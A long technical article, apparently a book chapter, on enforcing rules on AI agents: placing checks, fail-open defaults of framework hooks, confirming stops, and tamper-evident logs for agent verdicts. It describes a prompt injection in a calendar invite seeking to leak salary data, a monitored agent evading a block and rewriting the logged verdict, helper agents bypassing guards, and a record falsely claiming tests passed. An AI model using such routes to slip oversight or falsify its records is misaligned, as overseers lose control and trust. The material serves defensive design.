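A monitor that can only watch an agent and halt it cannot enforce the rule "every customer who pays receives a ticket." The agent might still send the ticket at any moment after the payment, so the rule has never definitely been broken while the agent is running. Halting the agent before it sends the ticket would only ensure that the customer never gets one.

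Adding a deadline does not let the gateway guarantee that the customer gets a ticket. "The ticket arrives within 60 seconds" is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment, but the gateway cannot enforce it because it cannot stop the clock. If the rule allows 20 steps instead of 60 seconds, the gateway can enforce it by halting the agent before step 21, which satisfies the rule but leaves the customer without a ticket.

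An enforcement point can do more if it can hold actions back or add its own. The gateway could hold the payment until the ticket is ready and then release both together. If the ticket is never ready, the customer keeps the money. The company also needs a way to finish interrupted work, such as a program that looks for paid orders without tickets.

The first condition also excludes the rule "no message reveals what was in the file", which companies would like to have. Whether a message reveals anything depends partly on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and a single run does not show that. The rule in the table is a stricter substitute that also stops harmless messages.

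Schneider adds practical conditions that closely resemble Anderson's. The mechanism must be able to stop the program and see every relevant step, and the program must not be able to change the mechanism. Seeing every relevant step is hard because "send a message" has to include every way of sending one. For an office agent, that means calendar invitations and comments on shared documents as well as email.

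### Six places to put the check

The check can sit close to the agent, close to the thing it protects, or in between. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to get around, while one near the protected resource is harder to avoid but has less information about why the request was made. The table compares six places, including two that are not on their list: the service that issues credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access) and physical hardware.

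| Place | What it sees | Who can alter it | What does not pass it | How to confirm a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The task, the earlier steps and the planned call | Its developers, and the agent if it can edit the program's files | Calls by other programs, including helper agents that run separately | Check from outside that the program has ended. |
| A wrapper around each tool | The tool's name and arguments | Usually the same developers, and the agent if it can edit the wrapper | Tools without a wrapper, and side effects inside a tool | Ask the tool whether any work is still running. |
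| A network gateway | The request and its credentials, if the gateway can decrypt them | Gateway and network administrators | Actions on the agent's own machine, and other network routes | Look for open sessions at the database. |
| The operating system | Files, programs and connections, but not their purpose | The machine's administrators, and any program with their rights | What other machines do in response to a permitted request | List the agent's remaining processes. |
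| The credential service | Who wants access to what, but usually not each use | Administrators of the service | Use of credentials it has already issued | Try the old credential and check that the database refuses it. |
| Physical hardware | Power or a connection, but no content | Anyone with physical access, and network administrators if the device has remote control | Copies of the agent elsewhere, and orders already sent | Measure the current or test the connection. |

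Surapani and colleagues illustrate the differences with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden request to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant prepares the email.

A guard next to the model can inspect the planned email and block it. It cannot detect that the idea came from an invitation unless other software tracks where text came from, and it misses the email entirely if a helper agent calls the email tool by another route. A wrapper around the email tool reliably receives the outside address but cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted. The email gateway receives a valid credential and an outside address, so it has to refuse all outside mail or let this message through. Only a guard that follows the whole task can refuse this particular email for the right reason, but a call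 can bypass that guard, and only a check at the email service can then stop it.

For these reasons they recommend several layers of checks. Layers combine predictably, because an action on a route with several checks goes ahead only if all of them allow it. Adding layers therefore causes more false refusals, as it does with two monitors that can each stop an action. A layer also protects only against actions that pass through it, so two checks on the same network route can't stop a command run on the agent's own machine.

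The operating system is good at limiting damage to the machine itself. It can keep an agent out of a directory or prevent it from starting other programs. But it cannot distinguish a refund to the wrong person from any other encrypted connection to the payment service.

A credential service can cut off many routes at once, but how quickly depends on the credential. An ordinary API key, a secret string that identifies a program to a service, works for anyone who has it, and administrators usually have to cancel it by hand. A short-lived token expires by itself. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving the agent one credential that only proves which program it is, and issuing a second for a specific action after the system has evaluated the proposed call. The credential service then takes part in each decision. One problem they consider unsolved is how to cancel authority that has already spread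 to helper agents, stored data and waiting calls.

Hardware enforcement is the least selective option. Cutting the power to a server stops everything on it, including programs that don't respond to other commands, but it also stops harmless work and may interrupt a database change halfway. It doesn't reverse a refund that the bank has already accepted.

The gateway is still the ticket company's best main enforcement point, provided that only the gateway holds the database password. The database can add its own limit by denying the gateway's account the right to delete tables. A check in the agent's program can explain a refusal early, so that the agent can choose another plan, but the company should not depend on it.

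### Hooks and guardrails in two frameworks

Many developers start with the checks that come with their agent software. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, calls them hooks. A hook can be a command, a web service, a tool or a question to a language model, and Claude Code runs it at set points in a session. "PreToolUse" hooks run before a tool call and can block it, while "PostToolUse" hooks run after the tool has acted.

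A command hook reports its result mainly through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. The table shows what happens before a tool call, both by default and when "onFailure" is set to "block".

| Result of the hook | By default | With "onFailure" set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0 and a "deny" decision | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
| Exit code 0 and no output | Leaves the call to the normal permission check | The same |
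| Exit code 2 | Blocks the call, even if the output says "allow" | The same |
| Exit code 1 or any other, with no valid decision | Does not block | Blocks the call |
| The hook cannot start, for example because its path is wrong | Does not block | Blocks the call |
| The hook runs out of time | Does not block | Blocks the call |
| A web service returns an error status | Does not block | Blocks the call |

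Several of these defaults could surprise a careful developer. Programs conventionally exit with code 1 when they fail, so a checking script that crashes usually lets the call through. A web service that answers "403 Forbidden" also fails to block the call, because Claude Code only recognizes a refusal inside a successful response. Anthropic warns about the exit code and mistyped paths, and advises developers to watch for error notices when they first run a hook that enforces a policy. After a timeout, Claude Code still applies its ordinary permission check, which may ask the user or refuse the call.

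The defaults also vary. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, a callback hook that times out blocks the call. On Windows computers without Git Bash, some failing command hooks block calls that they would let through elsewhere. A company with different kinds of computers should therefore set "onFailure" explicitly and test it on each kind. The setting requires version 2.1.295 or later and works for command and web hooks, but has no effect on hooks that run in the background. A background hook can report a problem, but its "deny" comes too late to stop the call.

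A hook also has to match the right tools. The full name of a database tool supplied by a plugin includes the plugin's name, so a hook written for the shorter name never runs. Anthropic describes one of the filters for shell commands as best-effort and recommends the permission system for firm rules.

An administrator can make a hook mandatory by putting it in the managed settings, so that users cannot switch it off through their own settings. The option "allowManagedHooksOnly" also blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins. Managed hooks run even when a helper agent inside Claude Code calls a tool. But a managed hook with a wrong path still blocks nothing by default, so the administrator has to set "onFailure" as well.

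OpenAI's Agents SDK, a programming library, provides checks called guardrails. As of early 2026, an input guardrail, which checks the user's request, ran alongside the agent by default. It ended the run if it found a problem, but by then the agent could already have used a tool. Developers could make the guardrail finish before the agent started, which added some delay. Tool guardrails could check a call before the tool ran, but only for tools that developers had written as functions, not for those that OpenAI hosts. Guardrails are part of the developer's program, so anyone who can change the program can remove them. A company that wants to make them mandatory has to control which versions of the program run, or put the essential check in a gateway.

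### Confirming that a stop took effect

A "block" on a single waiting call is easy to confirm, because the gateway never sends the statement. It is harder to confirm that an agent has stopped in the middle of its work, because the gateway's report shows only what the gateway did. Process plants have the same problem with valves. A controller can send the order to close, but the valve may be stuck, so engineers fit a switch that shows the valve's position, and often a meter that shows whether anything still flows.

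For the ticket company, a stop at 14:00 could go as follows.

1. The gateway refuses new calls and records the number of the last one it allowed.
2. The database lists the statements that are still running for the agent. The company cancels them or waits for them to finish.
3. The credential service cancels the agent's tokens. A test request with one of the old tokens has to fail.
4. An administrator looks for work that the agent has handed to others, such as refunds waiting at the payment provider, scheduled jobs and helper agents.
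5. The gateway stores the stop on disk, so that a restart does not lift it.

The second step involves a choice that Saltzer and Schroeder recognised in 1975. If an owner withdraws access while somebody is using a file, letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting off access at once may badly disrupt their work. Databases make this easier, because cancelling a transaction undoes its partial changes. An email or a bank transfer cannot be undone this way, so the company can only record how far the agent got.

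It is tempting to take silence as confirmation. How much silence proves depends on how busy the agent was. If an agent acts at random moments, *r* times a second on average, the chance that a running agent does nothing for *t* seconds is

*e*^(−*r* × *t*)

The refund agent averages two actions a second, so if it were still running, five seconds of silence would happen by chance about once in 22,000 tries. A running agent that averages one action every ten minutes has a 61% chance of being silent for any given five minutes. Checking whether that agent has stopped requires a direct test, like the request with the old token.

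Evidence that a stop took effect should come from a component that did not carry it out. If a faulty gateway lets some calls through without recording them, its log will look correct, but the database's list of sessions will show the calls.

### Safety systems that stand apart from the controller

A chemical plant usually has two sets of controls. The process controller keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets, and engineers adjust it often. The safety system does much less. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, for example, it closes a valve or cuts the heating, whatever the process controller is doing. It typically has its own sensors, computer and valves. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, calls for the two systems to be independent enough that a fault in the controller does not disable the safety system.

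Shared faults weaken this arrangement, as they do with several monitors. Suppose the controller lets the pressure rise too high once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one such occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous event happens

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year

or once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of the controller's failures also disable the safety system, perhaps because both use the same pressure sensor. The rate becomes

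0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006 times a year

or about once in 170 years. The shared sensor matters more than the quality of the safety system.

An AI agent's tools and its monitor often share more than a sensor, and may run on the same machine, use the same account and read the same description of each action. The ticket company could add a separate limit inside the database that blocks the deletion of more than 500 accounts a day, even if the gateway approves it. It would need no language model, network message or information about the task. The limit would not stop the deletion of 212 wrong accounts, but it would prevent the loss of the whole customer table if the monitor and the gateway both failed.

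The comparison is limited because an agent may have no safe state to stop in. Engineers can usually define one for a plant, such as heating off and valves closed, and design the safety system to reach it. For an agent halfway through moving customer records, somebody may first have to create one, for example by making the move in steps that the database can undo.

### Triton

In August 2017, a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly. Investigating the shutdown, engineers found that intruders had reached the computer used to program the plant's safety controllers and had used it to put their own software, later named Triton, into the controllers. The controllers had redundant processors that checked one another. One of these checks failed, so the controllers went into their safe state and stopped the process, and nobody was hurt.

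The safety system was separate equipment, but the intruders could reach it over the plant's networks. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent changes to their software during normal operation, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. A plant can fix these weaknesses by isolating the engineering computer from other networks, keeping the key in the position that blocks changes, and raising an alarm whenever somebody turns it.

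The shutdown was well designed, but it was also lucky, because the intruders apparently did not intend it. If their software had worked as planned, the controllers might have continued to look healthy while no longer able to protect the plant. An earlier shutdown, in June, reportedly did not expose the intrusion because staff took it for an equipment fault. The safe state protected the plant both times, but the second shutdown was more useful because someone investigated the cause.

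When the ticket company's gateway halts without an obvious reason, an administrator should copy its program and settings and compare them with the approved versions before restarting it. An automatic restart might restore ticket service sooner, but it could also erase the only sign that somebody had changed the gateway.

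## Logs that reveal later changes

An administrator who investigates an unexplained halt will start with the gateway's log, but whoever changed the gateway may have changed the log too. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that experienced attackers often target the logging system first. A monitored agent with write access to the log could evade a "block" and then change the logged verdict to "allow". The company that operates the log may also have a reason to change it. If a customer sues over a deleted account, the case may depend on whether the monitor allowed the deletion, and the company can edit the only record. Even an honest company could not prove that it hadn't changed the log.

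A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable but does not prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explain that only hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout, stops someone from deleting entries. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but it does not prescribe cryptographic protection for the records. According to Zhao, the recording requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

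### A chain of hashes

The simplest construction links each entry to the one before it. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*th entry and H a hash function. With every entry, the gateway stores

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far. The table shows a log of four verdicts before and after somebody edits the second one. It uses made-up hashes of four characters, where a real SHA-256 hash would have 64.

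| Entry | Verdict | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow: list the accounts marked "test" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Block: delete every account (edited to "Allow") | 90ab | 3d52 |
| 3 | Allow: delete the 212 listed accounts | e417 | 5f08 |
| 4 | Allow: refund €40 | 2b96 | c8d0 |

Suppose the editor changes only the word "Block" in entry 2. A checker computes the hash of 7c1e and the edited entry and gets 3d52, but the log contains 90ab, so the chain breaks at entry 2. If the editor replaces 90ab with 3d52, the break moves to entry 3, because the gateway calculated e417 from 90ab. The editor can repair that entry and then the next, until the log contains the whole last column and every link passes the check.

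Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who holds the whole chain can edit an entry and recompute the hashes after it. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library for AI workflows, records an event with its hash in 22 microseconds. At that speed, somebody could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 22 seconds. The only trace of the edit is that the newest hash has changed from 2b96 to c8d0. Anyone who noted 2b96 beforehand can show that the log has changed.

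The newest hash in the log must also be stored where someone who can edit the log cannot change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, records its decisions in a hash chain and lets the operator copy the newest hash to outside storage that does not allow overwriting. Without that copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole log table unnoticed.

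### Keys that the gateway erases

The gateway could add a MAC to each hash, so that no one could rebuild the chain without a secret key. But an intruder who took over the gateway would find the key there. In a 1997 report, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed changing the key repeatedly and erasing the old ones. They developed the theory in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). Schneier and Kelsey built a similar scheme in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). For the ticket company, it would work like this.

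1. The gateway creates a random key *k*₁ and sends it over a protected connection to a trusted machine, such as a server at the company's outside auditor.
2. For entry *i*, the gateway computes the chain hash *h*ᵢ and a tag, *t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ).
3. It computes the next key, *k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ), and overwrites *k*ᵢ.
4. The trusted machine later recomputes all the keys from *k*₁ and checks the tags.

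Anyone with key 501 can compute key 502 but not key 500. Suppose an intruder takes over the gateway just after entry 500.

| What the intruder does | What the trusted machine finds |
|---|---|
| Changes entry 300 | The tag is wrong, because making a new one takes key 300, which no longer exists on the gateway. |
| Removes entry 300 and moves the later ones up | The tags are wrong from that point on. |
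| Writes a false entry 501 | Nothing is wrong, because the intruder has key 501. |
| Deletes entries 480 to 500 | The remaining 479 entries are all valid. |

If the intruder arrives before the gateway has erased key 500, entry 500 is exposed as well. Schneier and Kelsey also derive each entry's encryption key from the same series, so the intruder cannot read the earlier entries either. This matters when verdicts contain customers' names.

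The trusted machine has to check every tag, because Ma and Tsudik describe how an intruder can defeat a check of only the newest one. Each hash depends on all earlier entries, so an intruder who edits entry 300 rebuilds the hashes from there. The intruder then leaves the old tags in place and writes entry 501 with a valid tag. The newest tag is correct, and only the tags for entries 300 to 500 reveal the edit.

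The auditor could still use the first key to forge the whole log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) removes this problem by using public-key cryptography instead. The company could also have kept a copy of the first key, and it cannot prove otherwise. Evolving keys therefore protect an honest company against a later intruder, but they don't stop the company itself from deceiving a customer.

### Cutting off the newest entries

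An intruder usually wants to remove the traces of the break-in, which are in the newest entries. If the intruder deletes those entries, the remaining log is still valid, as the last row of the table shows. The intruder can't write a replacement for entry 480, because that key is gone, so the log stops there. If the gateway is sometimes quiet for an hour, an hour may pass before anyone becomes suspicious. Ma and Tsudik found that this attack, called truncation, worked against both of the early schemes.

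They fix this with a single running tag for the whole log. The gateway folds each entry's tag into the running one and erases the separate parts. After entry 500, it has one tag that covers all 500 entries. To cut the log back to entry 479, the intruder would need the tag that covered only the first 479 entries, which no longer exists.

A failed check of a single tag shows that something has changed, but not where. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a Linux logging system that saves the running tag from time to time so that an auditor can narrow down where the change occurred. Nitro encrypts the saved tags because an intruder could otherwise put an old one back and delete everything logged after it.

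Another fix is to add an entry to the log at fixed times, so that a missing piece leaves a visible gap. The logging service journald, which almost all modern Linux distributions install by default, can do this. In one example, it seals the log every 15 minutes with a key for that period and then destroys the key. If somebody cuts the last hour off the log, four seals should be missing.

For years, however, journald's checking tool did not look for missing seals. Dörre and Ottenhues found this flaw and two others in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*. All three dated from the introduction of sealing in 2012. The mathematics behind the seals was sound, but it depended on checks that the tool left out. The tool also accepted entries with old dates under a recent key, so an intruder could invent past events. Since version 255 of systemd, the software package that includes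 journald, the tool has checked that the periods are continuous and that old entries are not sealed with newer keys. The third flaw let an intruder hide entries from filtered searches by changing the log's index, and the researchers recommend checking the index thoroughly too.

The ticket company's gateway can do the same by writing a heartbeat to the log every minute, even when it has no verdict to record.

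### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that a single entry is in the log. If the auditor has the newest hash and wants proof of entry 2, the company has to send at least a hash for every later entry. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this takes about 800 megabytes. Their design needs 3 kilobytes because it arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. Here is such a tree for the four verdicts.

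```
               R = H(E, F)
              /           \
      E = H(A, B)       F = H(C, D)
       /       \         /       \
      A         B       C         D
      |         |       |         |
   entry 1   entry 2  entry 3   entry 4
```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of the entries. E and F are hashes of pairs, and the root R depends on everything below it. (Practical designs put one prefix in front of entries and another in front of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

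To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company sends the auditor the entry and the hashes A and F. The auditor hashes the entry to get B, computes E from A and B, and computes the root from E and F. If the result matches the root R that the auditor already has, the log with that root contains this entry in this position. If the entry had been edited, B would be different and the result would not match R. The auditor does not need the other three verdicts.

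The tree also allows a short proof that a log has only grown. Suppose the gateway adds two verdicts with hashes G and K. Their pair is J = H(G, K), and the new root is

R′ = H(R, J)

The company sends J. The auditor, who kept the old root R, computes H(R, J) and compares it with R′. A match shows that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. The proof needs only J because four is a power of two. If the old root covered only three entries, it would be H(E, C), and the company would send C, D, E and J. The auditor can compute both the old root and the new one from these.

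Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, and a proof that an entry is included needs one hash per level, or about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries. A million is just under 2²⁰, so the proof for a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion entries, it needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### How fast such logs are

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach replayed log entries from 13 servers in their department. On one processor core, their prototype handled 1,750 entries a second, while the servers produced only about ten. The prototype spent 83% of its time signing a new root for each entry, and would have reached 10,500 entries a second if other hardware had done the signing.

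Software has become faster since then. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* announces a Google library for building complete logs of this kind. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a Merkle tree for small connected devices.

| System | Entries per second | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach, 2009 | 1,750 | Merkle tree with a signature for each entry, one core |
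| *AuditWeave* | About 44,600 | Hash chain, one core |
| *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* | Over 130,000 | Merkle tree |
| Tessera | Over 10,000 | Complete log on a file system |
| Tessera | 5,000 | Complete log on Google Cloud |

These rates show that a log could handle more verdicts than the ticket company would produce. Fifty agents each making two refunds a second would produce 100 verdicts a second, and Tessera's performance notes report more than 1,500 entries a second on a small virtual machine that Google provides free. The rates come from different machines and different amounts of work, so they don't show which system is fastest.

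The delay for a single entry can matter more than the rate. On that small machine, adding an entry to the tree took 1.2 seconds on average. A gateway that waited for this before every action would slow the agent noticeably. It could wait only before deletions and large payments, and save the entry to its own disk before other actions.

Speed is a harder problem when a company logs every request that programs make to the operating system, as it might on the machine where an agent runs. The logging system also has to protect each entry immediately, because an intruder may gain full control moments after the system logs the attack. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues measured how much of the log several systems lost under the heaviest load in seven stress tests.

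| System | Protection against changes | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

Adding cryptography to a fast logger made it lose far more entries, while Nitro, which was designed with cryptography from the start, lost fewer than the original logger did without it. A variant called Nitro-R reduces the work further by dropping repeated entries, usually those within one second of each other. This suits a program that reads the same file many times, but dropping repeated verdicts would be a mistake, because ten identical refunds issued within a second are separate payments that should each be logged.

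### Two versions of one log

A Merkle tree does not stop the company from keeping two logs and showing them to different people, which engineers call a split view. In the lawsuit over the deleted account, the company could show the court a log in which the monitor allowed the deletion and show its insurer one in which the monitor blocked it and the agent got around the block. Each log would have its own root, and every proof from that log would be correct for that root.

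The court and the insurer can expose this deception by comparing roots. The company signs a checkpoint, which contains the log's name, the number of entries and the root. If the court and the insurer have signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots, they have proof of the deception that anyone can verify.

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system built on these ideas. A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site, but the organisations that issue certificates sometimes make mistakes or suffer break-ins. Public logs list the certificates so that a site's owner can look for any they did not request. RFC 9162, the 2021 version of the standard, specifies the tree and both kinds of proof, though many working logs follow an older version or a newer interface. Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026) reports that the Tuscolo family of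 logs had 1.47 billion entries on 1 November 2026 and had gained 14.5 million in 24 hours, or about 168 a second.

A browser normally accepts the log's signed promise to add a certificate within a set time, without checking that the certificate is in the log. RFC 9162 also does not specify how the readers of a log should compare their checkpoints. Valsorda explains that users of newer transparency logs check the proof of inclusion itself and have stronger protection against split views. One such log holds the hashes of published software modules for the Go programming language.

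### Witnesses

Newer logs get this protection from witnesses, independent parties that sign a log's checkpoints. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, a witness signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with those the witness signed before. For the ticket company, the exchange would go like this.

1. The log sends the witness its new checkpoint, for 1,200 entries, and a proof that the log has only grown since the last one, for 1,000 entries.
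2. The witness checks the company's signature, and checks the proof against the root it stored last time.
3. If both are correct, it signs the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one.
4. An auditor accepts an entry only with a proof that leads to a checkpoint signed by enough witnesses.

A witness has little work to do. The specification *tlog witness* requires it to remember only the latest checkpoint for each log. The witness receives a number and a hash but no verdicts, so the company could ask its payment provider or even a competitor to act as one.

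How many signatures are enough follows from counting. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, the customers' software accepts a checkpoint with *q* signatures, and the auditor requires *m*. Any two such groups share at least *q* + *m* − *n* witnesses. An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions, so if up to *f* witnesses may be dishonest, a split view is impossible when

*q* + *m* − *n* > *f*

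A forum commenter, agwa, gives the example of a log whose users accept three signatures out of ten. Anyone who monitors that log needs eight signatures, even if every witness is honest, because a group of seven witnesses could have no member in common with the users' three. If both sides use the same threshold and two of the ten witnesses may cheat, each side needs seven signatures. agwa also warns that a log can hide recent entries by handing out an old checkpoint, so readers also have to check that the checkpoint is recent.

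The company can rewrite any entry that no outside checkpoint covers yet. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about agents, signs a checkpoint every 1,000 entries and promises detection only for changes made after the checkpoint. An agent that issues two refunds a second takes a little over eight minutes to produce 1,000 entries, while one that acts once a minute takes almost 17 hours. A log that grows slowly therefore needs checkpoints at fixed time intervals, perhaps every minute.

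Companies can use existing software for this. Tessera supports witnesses directly, either private ones or a growing public network, and Sigsum, another transparency log, has witness signatures built in. *The Agent Record* (The 1F916 Protocol Project, August 2026) proposed witness-signed logs specifically for AI agents, but it is an independent draft, not an adopted standard. Schneier and Kelsey suggested a simple version in the 1990s, in which machines write one another's newest hash into their own logs. The ticket company's gateway could do this with a business partner's server, and an edit would then require changing both logs.

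### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public ledger in a recorder for AI agents. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the verdict and the policy version, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the versions of the agent's code, and any other agent that requested the action. Because the verdict and the command are in the same entry, an investigator can check whether the enforcement point did what the monitor decided.

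The separate fields also make verdicts easier to find. In a simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for one guardrail's verdict returned 79 entries, only one of which was the right one. A search by field returned only that entry.

The recorder links every entry to the last and builds a Merkle tree for each batch of, for example, 100 entries. It then chains the batches. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the recorder computes

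*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

and posts *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The verdicts themselves stay with the company.

In tests with simulated workloads on one Apple computer, the full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the message to the ledger. The researchers estimate that posting the roots for 100,000 entries, or about 28 hours of work at one entry a second, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

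They also altered logs of 10,000 entries at ten different positions and checked which layers revealed the change.

| Change | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With the ledger too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed only changes to the final entry, which has no later hash to check it against. This means the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who did would have defeated the chain at all ten positions, and could have rebuilt the Merkle trees of any batch whose root had not been copied off the machine. The tests confirm that the program works as designed, but the 90% and 100% detection rates are not estimates of how often it would catch a capable intruder.

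Whether the ledger adds anything over witnesses depends on whether the parties to a dispute already agree on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that, of the methods they compare, only a public ledger lets two parties settle a dispute without such an agreement. They compare the ledger with signed summaries, timestamping services and transparency logs, and they assume that readers of a transparency log trust its operator. They do not include a log with independent witnesses, which requires much less trust in the operator, and they did not measure any alternative to the ledger.

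The ledger still requires some agreement, because a reader has to know which account on which ledger belongs to the recorder. The reader also still depends on the company for the entries and proofs. The ledger has an advantage when two companies' agents deal with each other and the companies share no witness, because either company can look up the posted roots later, even if the other has gone out of business. Within one company, the researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes a blockchain, acknowledges that timestamping services and transparency logs may offer similar protection under different trust assumptions.

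For the ticket company, a few witnesses are enough and cost less than a ledger. The company can add a ledger later as one more witness. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes this arrangement for Sigstore, a public log of software signatures.

### Someone has to check

A log that nobody examines gives no protection, however good its cryptography. By Crosby and Wallach's definition, a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check a given entry, because the operator can then change that entry without being caught.

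Spot checks find widespread changes but are poor at finding a few. If somebody has altered *k* of *n* entries and an auditor asks for proofs of *s* random ones, the chance of missing every altered entry is about

(1 − *k*/*n*)ˢ

If ten entries in a million have been altered, an auditor who checks 1,000 at random will miss all ten 99% of the time. It is better to recompute the whole log and compare the result with an outside checkpoint. At AuditWeave's speed, this takes less than half a minute for a million entries, so the auditor can do it every night.

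People also forget to read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists three checks of the log's operator and a fourth that looks for signs of wrongdoing in the entries. It warns that users who have done some of the checks easily believe they have done them all. If the monitor allowed a deletion that it should have blocked, the log can pass every cryptographic check for years while nobody notices the mistake in its entries. The checks also can't reveal an event that was never logged.

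A failed check shows that an entry has changed but does not restore the original. The company needs a second copy to do that, kept out of reach of anyone who can delete the first.

### Erasing personal data

Verdicts about refunds and accounts contain personal data. European law gives people a right to have such data erased in many situations, and companies limit how long they keep records. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the log should not contain the personal data. It can contain the decision and a hash of the details, with the details themselves encrypted and stored elsewhere.

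*aiAuthZ* clears the details of a log entry once they are older than the retention period, marks the entry as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The hashes still match because they cover the decision and a fingerprint of the details, not the encrypted text. An auditor can still confirm, for example, that the monitor allowed a refund at 14:02, but can no longer find out who received it.

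A plain fingerprint can reveal the details it was made from. If the only unknown part of an entry is an eight-digit account number, an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities in minutes and see which one matches. To prevent this, the gateway should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and delete that number when it deletes the details.

Erasing keys takes similar care. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, which it derives from a key for the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying an entry's key is not enough, because it can be regenerated from the batch key. The batch key can in turn be regenerated from a master secret, so destroying both keys is still not enough while that secret exists. If the ticket company instead gives each customer an independent random key, it can erase one customer's details by destroying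 every copy of that key, including backups. The researchers leave open whether erasing keys satisfies European law, which may depend on whether the remaining information can still be linked to a person.

A company may also want to delete whole entries, such as routine lookups, while keeping all refunds. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets it do this and prove that it deleted no refunds. Each node carries a label summarising the entries below it, for example whether any of them is a refund. The company can delete a branch that has no refunds and keep the branch's hash and label. An auditor can use these to verify that the branch contained no refunds. In a test on four million entries, Crosby and Wallach deleted about 98% of them, keeping only those from one server, and could discard 95% of the tree. Deletion prevents the company from producing some proofs that involve the missing branches, so the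 auditor has to finish those checks beforehand.

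## Events that never reach the log

Suppose the ticket company's auditor recomputes the entire log and finds every hash, signature and checkpoint correct. The log lists 400 refunds for the month, but the payment provider paid 401. The gateway never wrote an entry for one refund. Since nobody edited the log, there was no broken link for the auditor to find.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since a program wrote them, and it is complete if every event has an entry. Hash chains and checkpoints protect only integrity. Zhao notes that the financial auditing standard ISA 315 makes a similar distinction between completeness (every event is in the books) and occurrence (every event in the books really happened). A log can also fail to meet the occurrence requirement if the program writes a false entry.

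### A valid chain over a false record

A coding agent runs inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also records the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three of the frameworks keep a log that their software only adds to, but that same software writes the log.

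The researchers then tested what a hash chain adds. They added one to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding agent, and changed the code that saves the record. aider worked through 14 programming tasks twice. In the first 14 runs, the record left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it ended with a paragraph the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun all the tests and that they had passed.

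The chain verified in all 28 runs. If the events are *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ but the harness writes only *e*₁ and *e*₃, it computes

*h*₁ = H(*h*₀, *e*₁) and *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₃)

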